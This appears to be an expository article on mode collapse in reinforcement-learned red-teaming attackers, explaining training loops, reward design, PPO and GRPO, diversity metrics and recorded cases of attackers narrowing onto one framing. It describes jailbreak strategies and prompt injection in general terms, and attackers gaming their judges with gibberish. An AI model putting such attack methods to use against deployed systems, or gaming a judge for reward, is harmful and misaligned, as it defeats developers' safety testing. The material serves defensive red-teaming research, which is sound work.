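# Mode collapse and attack diversity in reinforcement-learned red teaming

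## How one language model is trained to attack another

Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses before an enemy does. For a language model, this means writing prompts that lead the model into behaviour its developers want to prevent, such as insulting a user, leaking private data or giving instructions for a crime. People first did this by hand. Since 2022 researchers have also trained language models to do it, often with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model produces outputs, receives a numerical score for each one, and shifts towards the outputs that score well. RL can produce attackers that succeed very often, but they tend towards mode collapse, in which their output narrows to a few attacks, or a few kinds of attack, although others would also succeed.

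In 2016 Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within 16 hours, after users had provoked it into racist and sexual posts that reached more than 50,000 followers. The company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked that one. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) start from this case in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. They argue that human testers are expensive, which limits both the number and the variety of the failures they find. At DeepMind, they had a language model write the tests instead. It produced half a million questions from one short instruction, while the dataset of human attacks they used for comparison contains 2,598 questions suited to opening a conversation.

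*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) compared four ways of generating tests, from plain sampling to reinforcement learning (RL). The RL attackers drew offensive replies most often, but their tests were less varied. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) and many later studies of RL attackers build on this work.

### Once round the loop

The set-up has three parts. The attacker is the language model in training. The target is the model under attack, and in the simplest arrangement its weights never change. The judge is a classifier, or another language model, that reads the target's answer and scores how far it counts as a failure. (Papers also call the attacker the red LM, and the target the victim or defender.)

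A round begins when the attacker writes a prompt. In the 2022 experiments, the attacker continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. Newer set-ups give the attacker more input. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft study, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) give it a specific harmful goal and an instruction that describes how to carry out the attack. The target then answers the attacker's prompt.

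For the judge, Perez and colleagues used a classifier that estimates the probability p that a reply is offensive, and they set the reward at −log(1 − p). This reward rises steeply as p approaches 1. A reply rated at 50% gives a reward of about 0.7, and one rated at 99% gives about 4.6. Any output without a question mark got −3, which kept the attacker writing questions. Bullwinkel and colleagues instead use GPT-4.1, a large language model, to score each answer out of ten on how closely it serves the goal (a), how harmful it is (c) and how detailed it is (d). The reward is a × (c + d) / 200. An answer with scores of 10, 8 and 6 gets 0.7, while an answer unrelated to the goal gets zero, however harmful it is.

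Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the attacker's weights to make prompts like the high-scoring ones more likely and prompts like the low-scoring ones less likely, and the next round starts. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained their attackers for 200 updates. They also ran the loop over whole conversations, in which the attacker reads each reply before writing its next message and receives a separate reward for each turn.

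RL suits the task because the algorithm needs only the score, not access to the internals of the target or the judge. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (Casper, Lin and colleagues, 2023) gives this as one reason for choosing RL, and adds that a trained attacker can keep producing new prompts efficiently. The attacker also starts as an ordinary language model, so it begins by writing ordinary sentences. Earlier search methods, which edited inputs character by character or word by word, often produced gibberish, which reveals little about what real users will encounter.

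The whole loop depends on the judge, however, and Casper and colleagues point out that a developer who already has a classifier that recognises the failure could use it to filter the target's outputs and skip the red teaming. This objection is fair for failures that a simple pattern can catch, such as a phone number. It is weaker when the developer wants to know which questions cause the failure and why, since a filter only blocks the answers. Casper and colleagues instead build the judge from the target's actual outputs, with human labels. For comparison, they trained one attacker against a classifier of false statements that had learned from an existing dataset. The attacker found toxic, nonsensical text that the classifier reliably marked as false, so it succeeded against the judge without revealing anything about the target.

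### The policy gradient and the KL penalty

In RL, the attacker is called a policy, π, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible output. A language model assigns probabilities one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability π(x) of a whole prompt x is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The reward r(x) is the judge's score for the answer to x. Training adjusts the attacker's weights to maximize the expected reward, which is the sum of π(x) × r(x) over all prompts.

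The obvious way to improve the weights is to compute how this sum changes with them, but r(x) passes through the target and the judge, which may be closed to inspection. Policy gradient methods get round the obstacle with an identity from calculus. The gradient of π(x) equals π(x) times the gradient of log π(x), so that

gradient of expected reward = average over sampled prompts of r(x) × gradient of log π(x).

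The developer can estimate the right-hand side from the prompts the attacker wrote, their scores, and the attacker's own probabilities. Subtracting the same number from every reward does not change this average, because probabilities always sum to one, but a well-chosen number makes the estimate much less noisy. Practitioners therefore replace the reward with the advantage A, the amount by which a prompt's reward exceeds the expected reward. Training then raises the probability of prompts with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one.

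Left to itself, this procedure will follow the reward wherever it leads. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the general reason for restraint: the score is at best a stand-in for what the developer wants, and a model that chases it too hard will over-optimise. The usual restraint is a KL penalty, a cost for moving the attacker's output probabilities away from those of the starting model, π₀. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It equals the average of log(π(x) / π₀(x)) over prompts that the attacker writes, which means that a developer can fold the penalty into the reward of each prompt:

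penalised reward = r(x) − β × log(π(x) / π₀(x)),

where β sets the strength. Suppose the starting model would write a certain prompt once in a thousand attempts and the trained attacker writes it every second time. The ratio is 500, its logarithm about 6.2, and with β = 0.1 the prompt loses 0.62 of its reward. A prompt that was improbable to begin with must therefore earn a great deal to become frequent.

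Perez and colleagues introduced the penalty term into red teaming to stop the attacker from collapsing onto one high-reward output. Their loss is a weighted sum, with weight α on the penalty and 1 − α on the RL loss, and they tried α at 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. They describe lowering α as giving up diversity for expected reward. The best possible attacker under such a penalty can be derived with simple mathematics, and the discussion of why collapse happens will use that result.

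### PPO and GRPO

Two algorithms account for most of the experiments in the following sections. The older one is proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. It addresses a weakness of the plain policy gradient, which uses each batch of samples for a single update. Reusing the batch saves effort, but Schulman and colleagues found that it often produces destructively large changes to the policy. PPO therefore watches the ratio ρ between the probability that the updated policy gives to an output and the probability that the policy gave it when the sample was taken. Its objective for each output is

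min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ),

where "clip" holds ρ within the stated limits. With ε = 0.2, an output with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and one with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, this version averaged 0.82. The same method without any limit averaged −0.39, worse than acting at random.

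PPO measures how much better than expected a reward is by subtracting a critic's prediction from it. The critic is a second network, or an extra part of the first, that learns to predict the reward. Perez and colleagues used A2C, an older relative of PPO that also has a critic, and Casper and colleagues used PPO itself.

Schulman and colleagues also tested a KL penalty as an alternative to clipping. It measures the distance from the policy just before the current update, so it limits how much each update changes the policy. Many small updates can still take an attacker any distance from the starting model. The KL penalty used in red teaming limits the total change because it measures the distance from the starting model itself.

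The newer algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on training a language model in mathematics, where the aim was to improve reasoning while using less memory than PPO. GRPO drops the critic. For each task the model writes a group of outputs, commonly eight or so, and the other members of the group supply the standard of comparison:

A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

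Suppose a group of eight attacks on the same goal is scored 1 for each success and 0 for each failure. If two succeed, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one succeeds, its advantage is +2.65. If seven succeed, each success has an advantage of only +0.38, and the single failure has −2.65. The same successful attack can therefore be reinforced strongly or weakly, depending on how many others in its group succeed. *OR Else* (2026) makes the related observation that the quality of the estimate depends on the size of the group and how much its rewards vary.

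If all eight attacks succeed, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and only the KL penalty updates the attacker. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores only samples with nonzero advantage and updates the model once enough have accumulated. In red teaming, a well-defended target may refuse every early attempt. Graded scores help because they distinguish a flat refusal from a partly useful answer. Bullwinkel and colleagues add a second reward for the prompt's faithfulness to the goal, adherence to the instructed approach and coherence, so that the attacker can learn before its first success.

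If a developer adds several rewards together before normalising them, a reward that varies little has almost no effect beside one that varies a lot. Bullwinkel and colleagues normalise each reward within the group, add them with fixed weights (1 for the attack, 0.5 for the prompt), and normalise the total again over the batch. Their other settings are typical of current practice: groups of eight, ε = 0.2, two updates per batch, and a KL penalty with β = 0.1. GRPO puts that penalty directly into the training loss, where it serves the same purpose as it would in the reward.

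### Why a red team wants many attacks

A real adversary needs only one attack that works, so an attacker model that finds one and always uses it has some value, because it proves that the target can be broken. Developers usually want more than proof, for two reasons.

Diversity matters first for measurement. Attackers are usually measured by their attack success rate, the share of attacks that the judge counts as successful. An attacker that has found only one trick can have a success rate of 90%, yet a thousand samples from it reveal a single weakness. Perez and colleagues ask for diverse tests to catch diverse failures. They note that if no test draws a harmful answer, the developer has evidence of low risk only on the kind of tests that the attacker wrote. A narrow attacker writes few kinds. Variety also helps with diagnosis. Perez and colleagues sorted some 18,000 failing questions into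 100 clusters by similarity, and saw from the clusters that the chatbot accepted premises it should have rejected and turned vulgar when questions touched on embarrassing moments. These faults call for separate examples in the chatbot's training data or instructions.

The second use of the attacks is to repair the target. In a summary for DeepMind's website, Perez and colleagues write that a developer can block phrases that recur in harmful answers, delete the offending passages from the training data, add an example of a good answer to the target's instructions, or train the target to make its harmful answer less likely. Later work mostly uses safety fine-tuning, which trains the target further on attacks paired with safe answers. If the attacker relies on one trick, the target may learn to refuse that trick and little else. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest this may explain why their own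 repaired target remained weak against a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) unlike the attacks it had trained on. They did not test this by training against a more varied attacker.

### Goal, strategy and wording

Attacks can vary in goal, strategy or wording, and much of the disagreement over remedies comes from papers using "varied" in different senses. The goal is the specific unwanted behaviour the attack tries to elicit, such as instructions for identity theft. The strategy is the kind of approach, such as presenting the request as research for a novel. The wording is the actual text, including whether the novel is a thriller or a crime story, who is supposedly writing it, and how the sentences are constructed.

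An attack's goal, strategy and wording can vary independently. In one experiment, Perez and colleagues generated question templates with a gap for the name of a social group, then filled the gap with one group after another to see which of them the chatbot would insult. This changed the goal each time but kept the wording and strategy the same. When Bullwinkel and colleagues added a bonus for less predictable word choice, the attacker's wording became more varied but its strategy hardly changed. Its framings spread from thrillers to documentaries, screenplays and training courses, but each one still placed the harmful request inside a harmless fictional or professional scenario.

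The design of the training loop also determines which aspects of the attacks can narrow. Bullwinkel and colleagues draw the goals at random from a fixed list, and their prompt reward falls to nearly zero when an attack strays from its goal, so their attacker cannot settle on one harm, though it can still settle on one way of asking. The 2022 set-up gives the attacker no goal and rewards it for any question that draws an offensive reply, so subject, approach and phrasing can all narrow together.

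## How the diversity of attacks is measured

Researchers measure diversity with many formulas, which differ in how much they reflect variety in the attacks' goals, strategies and wording. Some formulas compare the texts of the attacks, either word by word or using a model that represents their meaning. Others sort the attacks into groups and count the groups.

### Overlap of words

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a ten-word attack contains eight 3-grams. BLEU, a score from machine translation, starts from the share of a text's n-grams that also occur in a set of reference texts. It combines these shares for n from 1 to 4 as a geometric mean, with a penalty for very short texts. Self-BLEU takes the attacker's own other outputs as the references:

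self-BLEU = average over attacks x of BLEU(x, all the other attacks).

A self-BLEU score near 1 means that the attacker keeps reusing the same phrases. Papers differ in the n-gram lengths they count and in whether a higher score means more or less variety. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) counts single words and reports 1 − self-BLEU, while *TriPlay-RL* (2026) adds up the scores for several n-gram lengths. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek and colleagues, 2026) reports self-BLEU itself, so its score of 0.98 describes an attacker that repeats itself almost completely. In the tables of *DiveR-CT* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a higher self-BLEU figure means more variety.

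Two relatives appear beside it. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams in the whole set of attacks divided by the total number of n-grams. The Jaccard distance between two attacks is

1 − (n-grams that both contain) / (n-grams that either contains).

All of these metrics measure wording, so they reflect a change in strategy or goal only if the words change too. When an attacker rewrites one framing in new words, as Bullwinkel and colleagues' attacker did, overlap falls even though the strategy stays the same. Perez and colleagues' question templates produce the opposite error, since overlap is high even though every attack has a different goal.

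Different measures can also rank the same attackers differently. Zhao and colleagues compared their attacker with one trained by the curiosity-driven method; both succeeded about 69% of the time. Their attacker was more varied on self-BLEU (0.834 against 0.802, where higher is better) but less varied on distinct-3 (0.648 against 0.673). The gaps are small, but a paper that reported only one of these measures would make one attacker look clearly more varied.

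### Distance between embeddings

To get past the words, researchers use an encoder, a model that turns a text into a list of numbers (an embedding) so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 when they point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts have nothing to do with each other. The usual measure of spread is

mean distance = 1 − average cosine similarity over all pairs of attacks.

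*AutoRed* (2025) gives this formula but allows a pair to be either two generated attacks or one attack and its seed text. With seed pairs, the formula measures how far the attacks are from their seed texts, so a thousand copies of one attack would score well if that attack were far from the seed texts.

Embedding distance combines differences in goal, strategy and wording, but nobody sets how much each one counts. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) warns that variety in embeddings does not guarantee variety in attack style or risk category. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, Tava (2026) found that an untrained attacker's texts were 0.211 apart on average when they shared a goal and 0.232 apart when their goals differed, an increase of only about a tenth.

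Zhao and colleagues also use the Vendi score, which estimates how many really different items a set contains. It starts from the table of similarities between all N attacks, divides the table by N, and takes its eigenvalues λ (numbers that summarise how many independent directions the table has):

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ log λ).

The score is 1 when all N attacks are identical and N when they are wholly unrelated. It works with any similarity measure, so it measures wording when the table of similarities holds n-gram overlaps, and a blend of meaning and wording when it holds cosine similarities.

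### Counting clusters

One way to measure diversity is to group similar attacks and count the groups. Kwon and colleagues call their version of this count unique attacks. Each attacker writes 1,024 prompts, and the target answers each one five times. A prompt succeeds if the judge's average score exceeds 0.5. Greedy clustering then groups the successful prompts at a similarity threshold of 0.7. This kind of clustering typically takes the attacks one at a time, adding each to a cluster whose first member it resembles closely enough or, if there is none, starting a new cluster.

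A cluster count and a mean distance can rank two attackers in opposite orders. Suppose attacker A has found two successful attacks, a request about fraud presented as fiction and a request about weapons disguised as a translation task, and writes three slightly different versions of each. Attacker B writes six attacks, all about fraud, each with a different strategy. Suppose also that A's versions of the same attack have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.1 to versions of the other attack, and that any two of B's attacks have a similarity of 0.6. If distance is one minus similarity, the mean distance between pairs of attacks is 0.56 for A and 0.40 for B, so A ranks as more diverse. If attacks with a similarity above 0.8 are grouped together, A has two clusters and B has six, so B ranks as more diverse.

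Each attacker has 15 pairs of attacks. Six of A's pairs lie 0.05 apart and nine lie 0.9 apart, so A's mean distance is (6 × 0.05 + 9 × 0.9) / 15 = 0.56. All of B's pairs lie 0.4 apart, so B's mean is 0.40 and A looks more diverse. Greedy clustering at a similarity threshold of 0.7 reverses the order, with two clusters for A and six for B. The Vendi score also ranks B higher, at 3.2 against 2.4 for A. If the clustering threshold drops to 0.5, all of B's attacks merge into one cluster and A again ranks higher. A covers more goals and B covers more strategies, so the developer has to decide which kind of variety matters before either ranking is very useful.

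Real attackers produce the same reversals. Kwon and colleagues compared several, including Jailbreak-R1, which its developers trained with GRPO, a standard GFlowNet, and their own Stable-GFlowNet. (A GFlowNet is a training method whose aim is to produce each attack in proportion to its reward.)

| Measure | Jailbreak-R1 | GFlowNet | Stable-GFlowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks out of 1,024 | 79 | 962 | 976 |
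| Clusters, greedy at 0.7 | 78 | 15 | 107 |
| Clusters, HDBSCAN | 8 | 18 | 81 |
| Risk categories reached | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Diversity score (higher = more varied) | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | 0.07 | 0.98 | 0.64 |

The diversity score, apparently the mean embedding distance, and self-BLEU are both averages over three trials. Jailbreak-R1 is far ahead on both, but Stable-GFlowNet ranks first under either clustering method. The clustering method also affects how the other attackers compare. Jailbreak-R1 has five times as many clusters as the standard GFlowNet under greedy clustering but fewer than half as many under HDBSCAN. HDBSCAN forms clusters from dense regions and leaves out isolated points as noise, so it finds few clusters for an attacker whose successes are few and scattered. Greedy clustering gives every isolated success its own cluster.

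### Coverage and entropy of labels

The measures above take no account of what kind of attack each text is. A researcher who has a list of kinds can label the attacks and work with the labels. The simplest such measure is coverage:

coverage = categories with at least one successful attack / all categories.

A category count measures different things depending on the list of categories. Kwon and colleagues count the harm categories of Llama Guard 3, the safety classifier that also serves as their judge, so their figure measures the diversity of attackers' goals. The figure also depends on how the classifier assigns categories. None of their attackers scored in the sexual crime category, and they found that the classifier mostly labeled such attacks as violent crime.

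In *AutoPI*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) apply the same formula to strategies. They study prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or document that an AI agent will read. They use a published taxonomy that sorts ways of building an injection into six classes, which are divided into 34 techniques and 132 sub-techniques, and they report coverage at each level. An attacker can reach all six classes and still miss many techniques, so a coverage figure means little unless the reader knows how broad its categories are.

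One argument for measuring coverage is that a single working technique is enough to break a target, so its true robustness is its robustness against the class of attack it resists least. An evaluation that tries only some classes may miss that one, and can therefore overestimate robustness but not underestimate it. In one test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash held out in 60% of scenarios against a general adaptive attacker with 150 attempts. It held out in only 36% when the attacker had to stick to one structural trick, so the general search had evidently not exhausted that trick.

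Coverage ignores proportions. An attacker that uses hypothetical framing 99 times in a hundred and spreads its remaining attempts over the other strategies may have full coverage. Entropy takes account of the balance:

normalised entropy = −Σ p log p / log K,

where p is the share of attacks with each label and K is the number of labels. It is 0 when every attack has the same label and 1 when all labels are equally common. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, the earlier of the two Tava studies, uses seven strategies, such as role play, format transformation and hypothetical framing, plus "Other". In one training run the entropy ranged from 0.47 to 0.74 over the first 20 updates and from 0.29 to 0.38 over the last four, when hypothetical framing made up 79% to 85% of successful attacks. The follow-up uses a related index, the sum of the squared shares,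 which rises as one strategy takes over.

Entropy measures the diversity of strategies directly, provided the labels are right. Tava's program gives each attack the one label whose short description has the embedding nearest to the attack's, even if the attack combines two techniques. Differences between attacks with the same label don't affect the score, so it stays the same if an attacker goes from varied role plays to repeating a single one.

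### Attack diversity retention

Tava's own measure, attack diversity retention (ADR), follows one attacker through training and compares it with itself. At each checkpoint the attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 goals. For a goal b, let d_b(u) be the mean distance between the embeddings of those attacks after u training updates. Then

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0),

where both sums run over the goals with at least two valid attacks at both times. A valid attack has between 20 and 1,499 characters and does not open with a refusal. A value of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its initial spread, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter. In one run the mean distance fell from 0.228 to 0.137, which gives an ADR of 0.60.

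ADR compares only attacks on the same goal, so variety of goals does not affect it. Strategy and wording both affect it, and it cannot separate their effects. Two of Tava's attackers had narrowed about equally by ADR, ending at 0.64 and 0.62, but only the first had collapsed by strategy labels. Hypothetical framing accounted for 79% of successful attacks in the first run and 32% in the second, where contextual manipulation accounted for 30%. In the follow-up, Tava reanalysed the earlier runs and found one in which the attacker came to use its strategies more evenly (the sum of squared shares fell from 0.400 to 0.277) but wrote each of them more uniformly (the distance between attacks with the same strategy and goal fell from 0.208 to 0.130).

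The results for ADR and word overlap differ most. In the follow-up, ADR for an attacker trained alongside its target fell to 0.552 after 24 updates, a loss of almost half. The Jaccard distance between the 3-grams of the same attacker's texts stayed between 0.98 and 1.04 times its starting value. Tava attributes this to saturation, because the distance began at 0.95, close to its maximum of 1, and had no room to register change. The attacks had become more alike, since by the end 83% to 88% of the training attacks opened with the same four words. But two 50-word attacks that share only their first four words have 2 of 94 distinct 3-grams in common, a distance of 0.98, so a 3-gram measure would have missed the shared opening.

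### Matching attacks by length

A weakness of ADR is that embedding distance depends on text length. Before any training, Tava found mean distances of 0.239 to 0.261 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.196 to 0.208 among the longest third. Attacks grew during training, to about twice their initial length in two of the three runs, so the increase in length might explain part of the fall in ADR.

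To check how much of the decline length explains, Tava sorted pairs of attacks into three bands by average length: under 184 characters, 184 to 243, and 244 or more. Tava then compared trained with untrained attacks only within each band, and weighted each band by its share of the untrained attacker's pairs. A band counted only if both attackers had at least 15 pairs in it. Matching for length raised the final ADR values from 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63 to 0.71, 0.68 and 0.72. All three stayed clearly below 1, so length explains some of the decline but not most of it.

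The correction can also change how attackers rank. At an earlier check, one run had an ADR of 0.84 and another 0.79, but after matching their ADRs were 0.86 and 0.99.

The length-matched figures are less reliable than the unadjusted ones. The top length band has no upper limit, and in two of the runs at least 92% of the trained attacker's pairs fell into it from the eleventh update onwards, so pairs within that band still differed in length. The size of the correction also varies with the sample. In the follow-up, length adjustment raised the co-trained attacker's final ADR from 0.55 to 0.68, but on a fresh set of attacks from the same attacker it raised ADR only from 0.52 to 0.54.

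### Threshold, encoder and sample size

The number of clusters depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as the same. At a similarity threshold near 1, every text that is not an exact copy forms its own cluster, and the number of clusters approaches the number of successful attacks. At a low threshold, all attacks merge into one cluster. Kwon and colleagues found that as they raised the threshold, the counts for the two GFlowNet methods kept rising, while those for most of the other methods soon leveled off. The size of the GFlowNet methods' lead therefore depends on the threshold. Tava counts attacks as near-duplicates at a cutoff of 0.95. By the end of training, only 13% to 21% of attacks met it, although the attackers had lost more than a third of their spread. Paraphrases of one template can easily fall below such a strict cutoff.

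The effect of a similarity threshold also depends on the encoder. Kwon and colleagues chose 0.7 for all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Tava used bge-large-en-v1.5, under which the untrained attacker's texts for different goals had an average similarity of about 0.77, so clustering them at 0.7 would merge many attacks that ask for entirely different harms. Mean distances depend on the encoder too, so readers cannot safely compare figures from papers that used different ones. Tava's strategy labels come from the same encoder as ADR, so agreement between them is weak confirmation, and Tava lists a second encoder among the checks still to be done.

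Some diversity measures shift as the number of attacks grows. Coverage and cluster counts can only increase as an attacker writes more, and the Vendi score tends to increase too. Self-BLEU also tends to rise, because each attack has more texts to overlap with, but a higher Self-BLEU means less variety. Mean distance does not shift in this way, although small samples make it noisy. Researchers who use the measures that shift should therefore compare attackers on equal numbers of attacks.

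Diversity can be compared across equal numbers of attempts or equal numbers of successes. Kwon and colleagues gave every attacker 1,024 attempts, which left Jailbreak-R1 with 79 successes and Stable-GFlowNet with 976. Jailbreak-R1 could therefore have at most 79 clusters, however varied its attacks were. Counting per attempt is right for a developer who has a fixed budget of queries and wants to find as many different failures as possible. To learn how narrow an attacker has become, the developer should draw the same number of successes from each attacker before counting clusters. In the table, Jailbreak-R1's 79 successes fall into 78 clusters, while Stable-GFlowNet has about nine successes per cluster.

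### Counting only the attacks that succeed

Zhao and colleagues compute their main diversity scores on successful attacks only. Failed attacks reveal no weakness and are easy to vary, so even an attacker that wrote random words would have an excellent self-BLEU score. Including failures therefore makes every trained attacker look worse than it is compared with an untrained one.

The success rate still needs to be reported when diversity is measured only among successful attacks. In one set of experiments, an untrained attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time and a curiosity-trained attacker 87% of the time, but their successful attacks had similar self-BLEU diversity scores of 0.533 and 0.570. Their mean embedding distances differed much more, at 0.018 for the untrained attacker and 0.360 for the curiosity-trained one.

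ADR departs from this rule by including every valid attack, whether or not it succeeds. In Tava's follow-up, the mean distance among successful attacks was 0.70 to 0.93 times the mean distance among all valid attacks on the same goals. ADR therefore measures how varied the attacker's valid attacks are, and overstates the variety of the successful ones. The reason for including failed attacks is practical: the untrained attackers in the earlier study succeeded in only 20 of 624 attempts, too few to give most goals even one pair of successes as a baseline.

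Counting only successful attacks also makes measured diversity depend on the judge. Kwon and colleagues rescored their attacks with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier not used in training. Stable-GFlowNet's count of unique attacks fell from 134 to 107 and the standard GFlowNet's from 18 to 15, but Jailbreak-R1's fell from 75 to 23. Jailbreak-R1 started with few successes, nearly all of them distinct, so almost every attack the new judge rejected removed a cluster from its count.

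## What mode collapse is, and where it has been recorded

Mode collapse occurs when training narrows an attacker's output to a few attacks, or a few kinds of attack, although others would also succeed. A low diversity score alone does not show mode collapse, because the attacker's output may have been just as narrow before training, or no other attacks may have worked against the target.

Suppose a developer sorts attacks into seven strategies. Against one target, fictional framing succeeds 90% of the time, role play 80% and translation 70%, while the other four always fail. An attacker that starts with all seven and ends up dividing its attempts equally among the three effective ones has narrowed, but it has lost only attacks that fail. An attacker that ends up using only fictional framing has collapsed, because it no longer writes the role-play and translation attacks that would reveal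 further weaknesses. Its success rate is still higher, at 90% compared with 80% for the first attacker.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same narrowing in language models generally, "even when multiple valid responses exist". *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) adds that scoring outputs individually will not reveal it, because each output of a collapsed model does well on whatever the score measures. Detecting the loss requires comparing many outputs.

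Developers rarely know every attack that would succeed against a target. They usually infer mode collapse when an earlier version of the attacker, or an attacker from a separate training run, succeeded with an attack that the trained attacker does not write. This evidence is weaker if the target changes during training, because the target may have learned to refuse that attack.

Collapse also varies in severity. *Diversity seeking techniques for red teaming large language model* describes RL attackers "converging deterministically to a single output", and Zhao and colleagues describe deterministic policies in earlier work, but most recorded cases are milder.

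### What collapse gets confused with

An attacker exploits the judge when it earns reward for answers that are not real failures, often by writing gibberish. For example, Casper and colleagues trained an attacker against a ready-made classifier of false statements, which marked 95% of the target's completions as false, compared with 61% of the target's ordinary output. When they replaced human labels with labels from ChatGPT, the new classifiers marked 76% as false, up from 17%, and the attackers produced either toxic text or strings of code-like words.

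Exploitation and collapse need different fixes. A developer can detect exploitation by having a person or a second judge check the successes, and can fix it by improving the judge. Either problem can occur without the other, since an attacker may fool a judge in many different ways and a collapsed attacker may cause a real failure every time. The two can also occur together. For example, all ten examples that Casper and colleagues print from the runs with the ready-made classifier begin with the same word.

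A wrong score does not always mean that the attacker has learned to exploit the judge. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction in a study of financial-services systems at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. In one task, the attacker had to disguise a given piece of personal information so that a detector would miss it. The attacker could appear to win by leaving the information out, so the reward gives no credit unless the information is present. Separately, one author reviewed 274 suspicious attacks that the judge, Opus 4.8, had scored as successful, and confirmed that none had achieved its intended goal. These attacks were chosen as suspected errors, so they do not show how common such errors are.

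Token-level entropy, the attacker's average uncertainty about each next token, is also an unreliable sign of collapse. An attacker whose first token selects one of 100 different attacks with equal probability, and whose remaining 49 tokens are then fixed, has an entropy of only (ln 100)/50, or about 0.09 per token. Another attacker that always uses the same fictional framing, but chooses among three synonyms with equal probability at each of 50 positions, has an entropy of ln 3, or about 1.1 per token, even though its 3⁵⁰ possible texts all amount to one attack. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also distinguishes variety in token predictions from variety in generated outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

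Finally, an attacker may have been narrow before RL began. Perez and colleagues first fine-tuned their language model on the questions that had already drawn offensive replies, which raised its self-BLEU from 42.3 to 49.8 (out of 100, where higher means more repetition). RL with their strongest KL penalty then raised it only to 51.8. Someone who compared only the original model with the finished attacker would blame RL for a loss of diversity that mostly came from the fine-tuning.

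### Hard cases

An attacker that writes a thousand paraphrases of one hypothetical framing has collapsed in strategy if other strategies would succeed, however varied its wording. The paraphrases are still somewhat useful because they show that the target's weakness does not depend on an exact phrase. Whether an attacker counts as collapsed also depends on how finely the developer divides strategies. A request framed as a thriller and one framed as a training course count as the same strategy in a list of seven, but might count as two in a list of a hundred.

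An attacker may use many strategies but always seek the same kind of harm. This is mode collapse in its goals if the attacker was free to choose the harm, as in the 2022 set-up, and attacks that seek other harms would also succeed. If the developer supplied a narrow list of goals, the narrowness comes from that list.

Mode collapse is hardest to judge when an attacker has one good attack for each goal. Given 500 goals, it may write 500 quite different texts, which is enough if the developer only wants to know which harms are possible. But it reveals only one weakness per goal, so if others exist, it has collapsed within each goal. If the 500 attacks share a template and differ only in the goal, the problem is worse, because the attacker has also collapsed in strategy across goals.

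One test for collapse within goals compares success on the first attempt with success in any of several attempts. If an attacker repeats one attack per goal and the target always answers the same prompt in the same way, further attempts add no successes. At the last checkpoint, Tava's trained attackers succeeded on the first attempt for 73%, 58% and 81% of goals, but within eight attempts for every goal. Tava set the target to choose its most probable answer each time, so the extra successes came from attacks that differed in some way. By this test, the attackers had narrowed but had not settled on one fixed attack per goal.

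### Weaker penalties and narrower questions in 2022

Perez and colleagues were the first to document in detail the collapse of a language-model attacker trained with RL. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter language model, and the attacker was another copy of Gopher. They took 2,598 questions from each method and measured how often the chatbot's replies were offensive and how much the questions overlapped.

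| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU (lower = more varied) | Different 3-grams, share of all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained attacker | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Untrained, shown earlier questions | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% |
| Fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| RL, KL weight 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| RL, KL weight 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| RL, KL weight 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
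| Human adversaries | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At a KL weight of 0.4, the RL attacker was about as successful and as varied as the human adversaries. The lower weights tripled its success rate but cut its share of distinct 3-grams by more than half. The attackers ranked in the same order on two other measures of variety, one based on word frequencies and the other on 3-gram entropy, so the result does not depend on which of these word-based metrics is used.

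At the weakest penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", as in questions about what the chatbot would do if it were invisible. The attacker had already written such questions before RL training, and Perez and colleagues had found them in a cluster of successful questions about acting without consequences. Other clusters, including questions about embarrassing moments, had also drawn offensive replies. The attacker therefore abandoned approaches that worked, which meets the second half of the definition.

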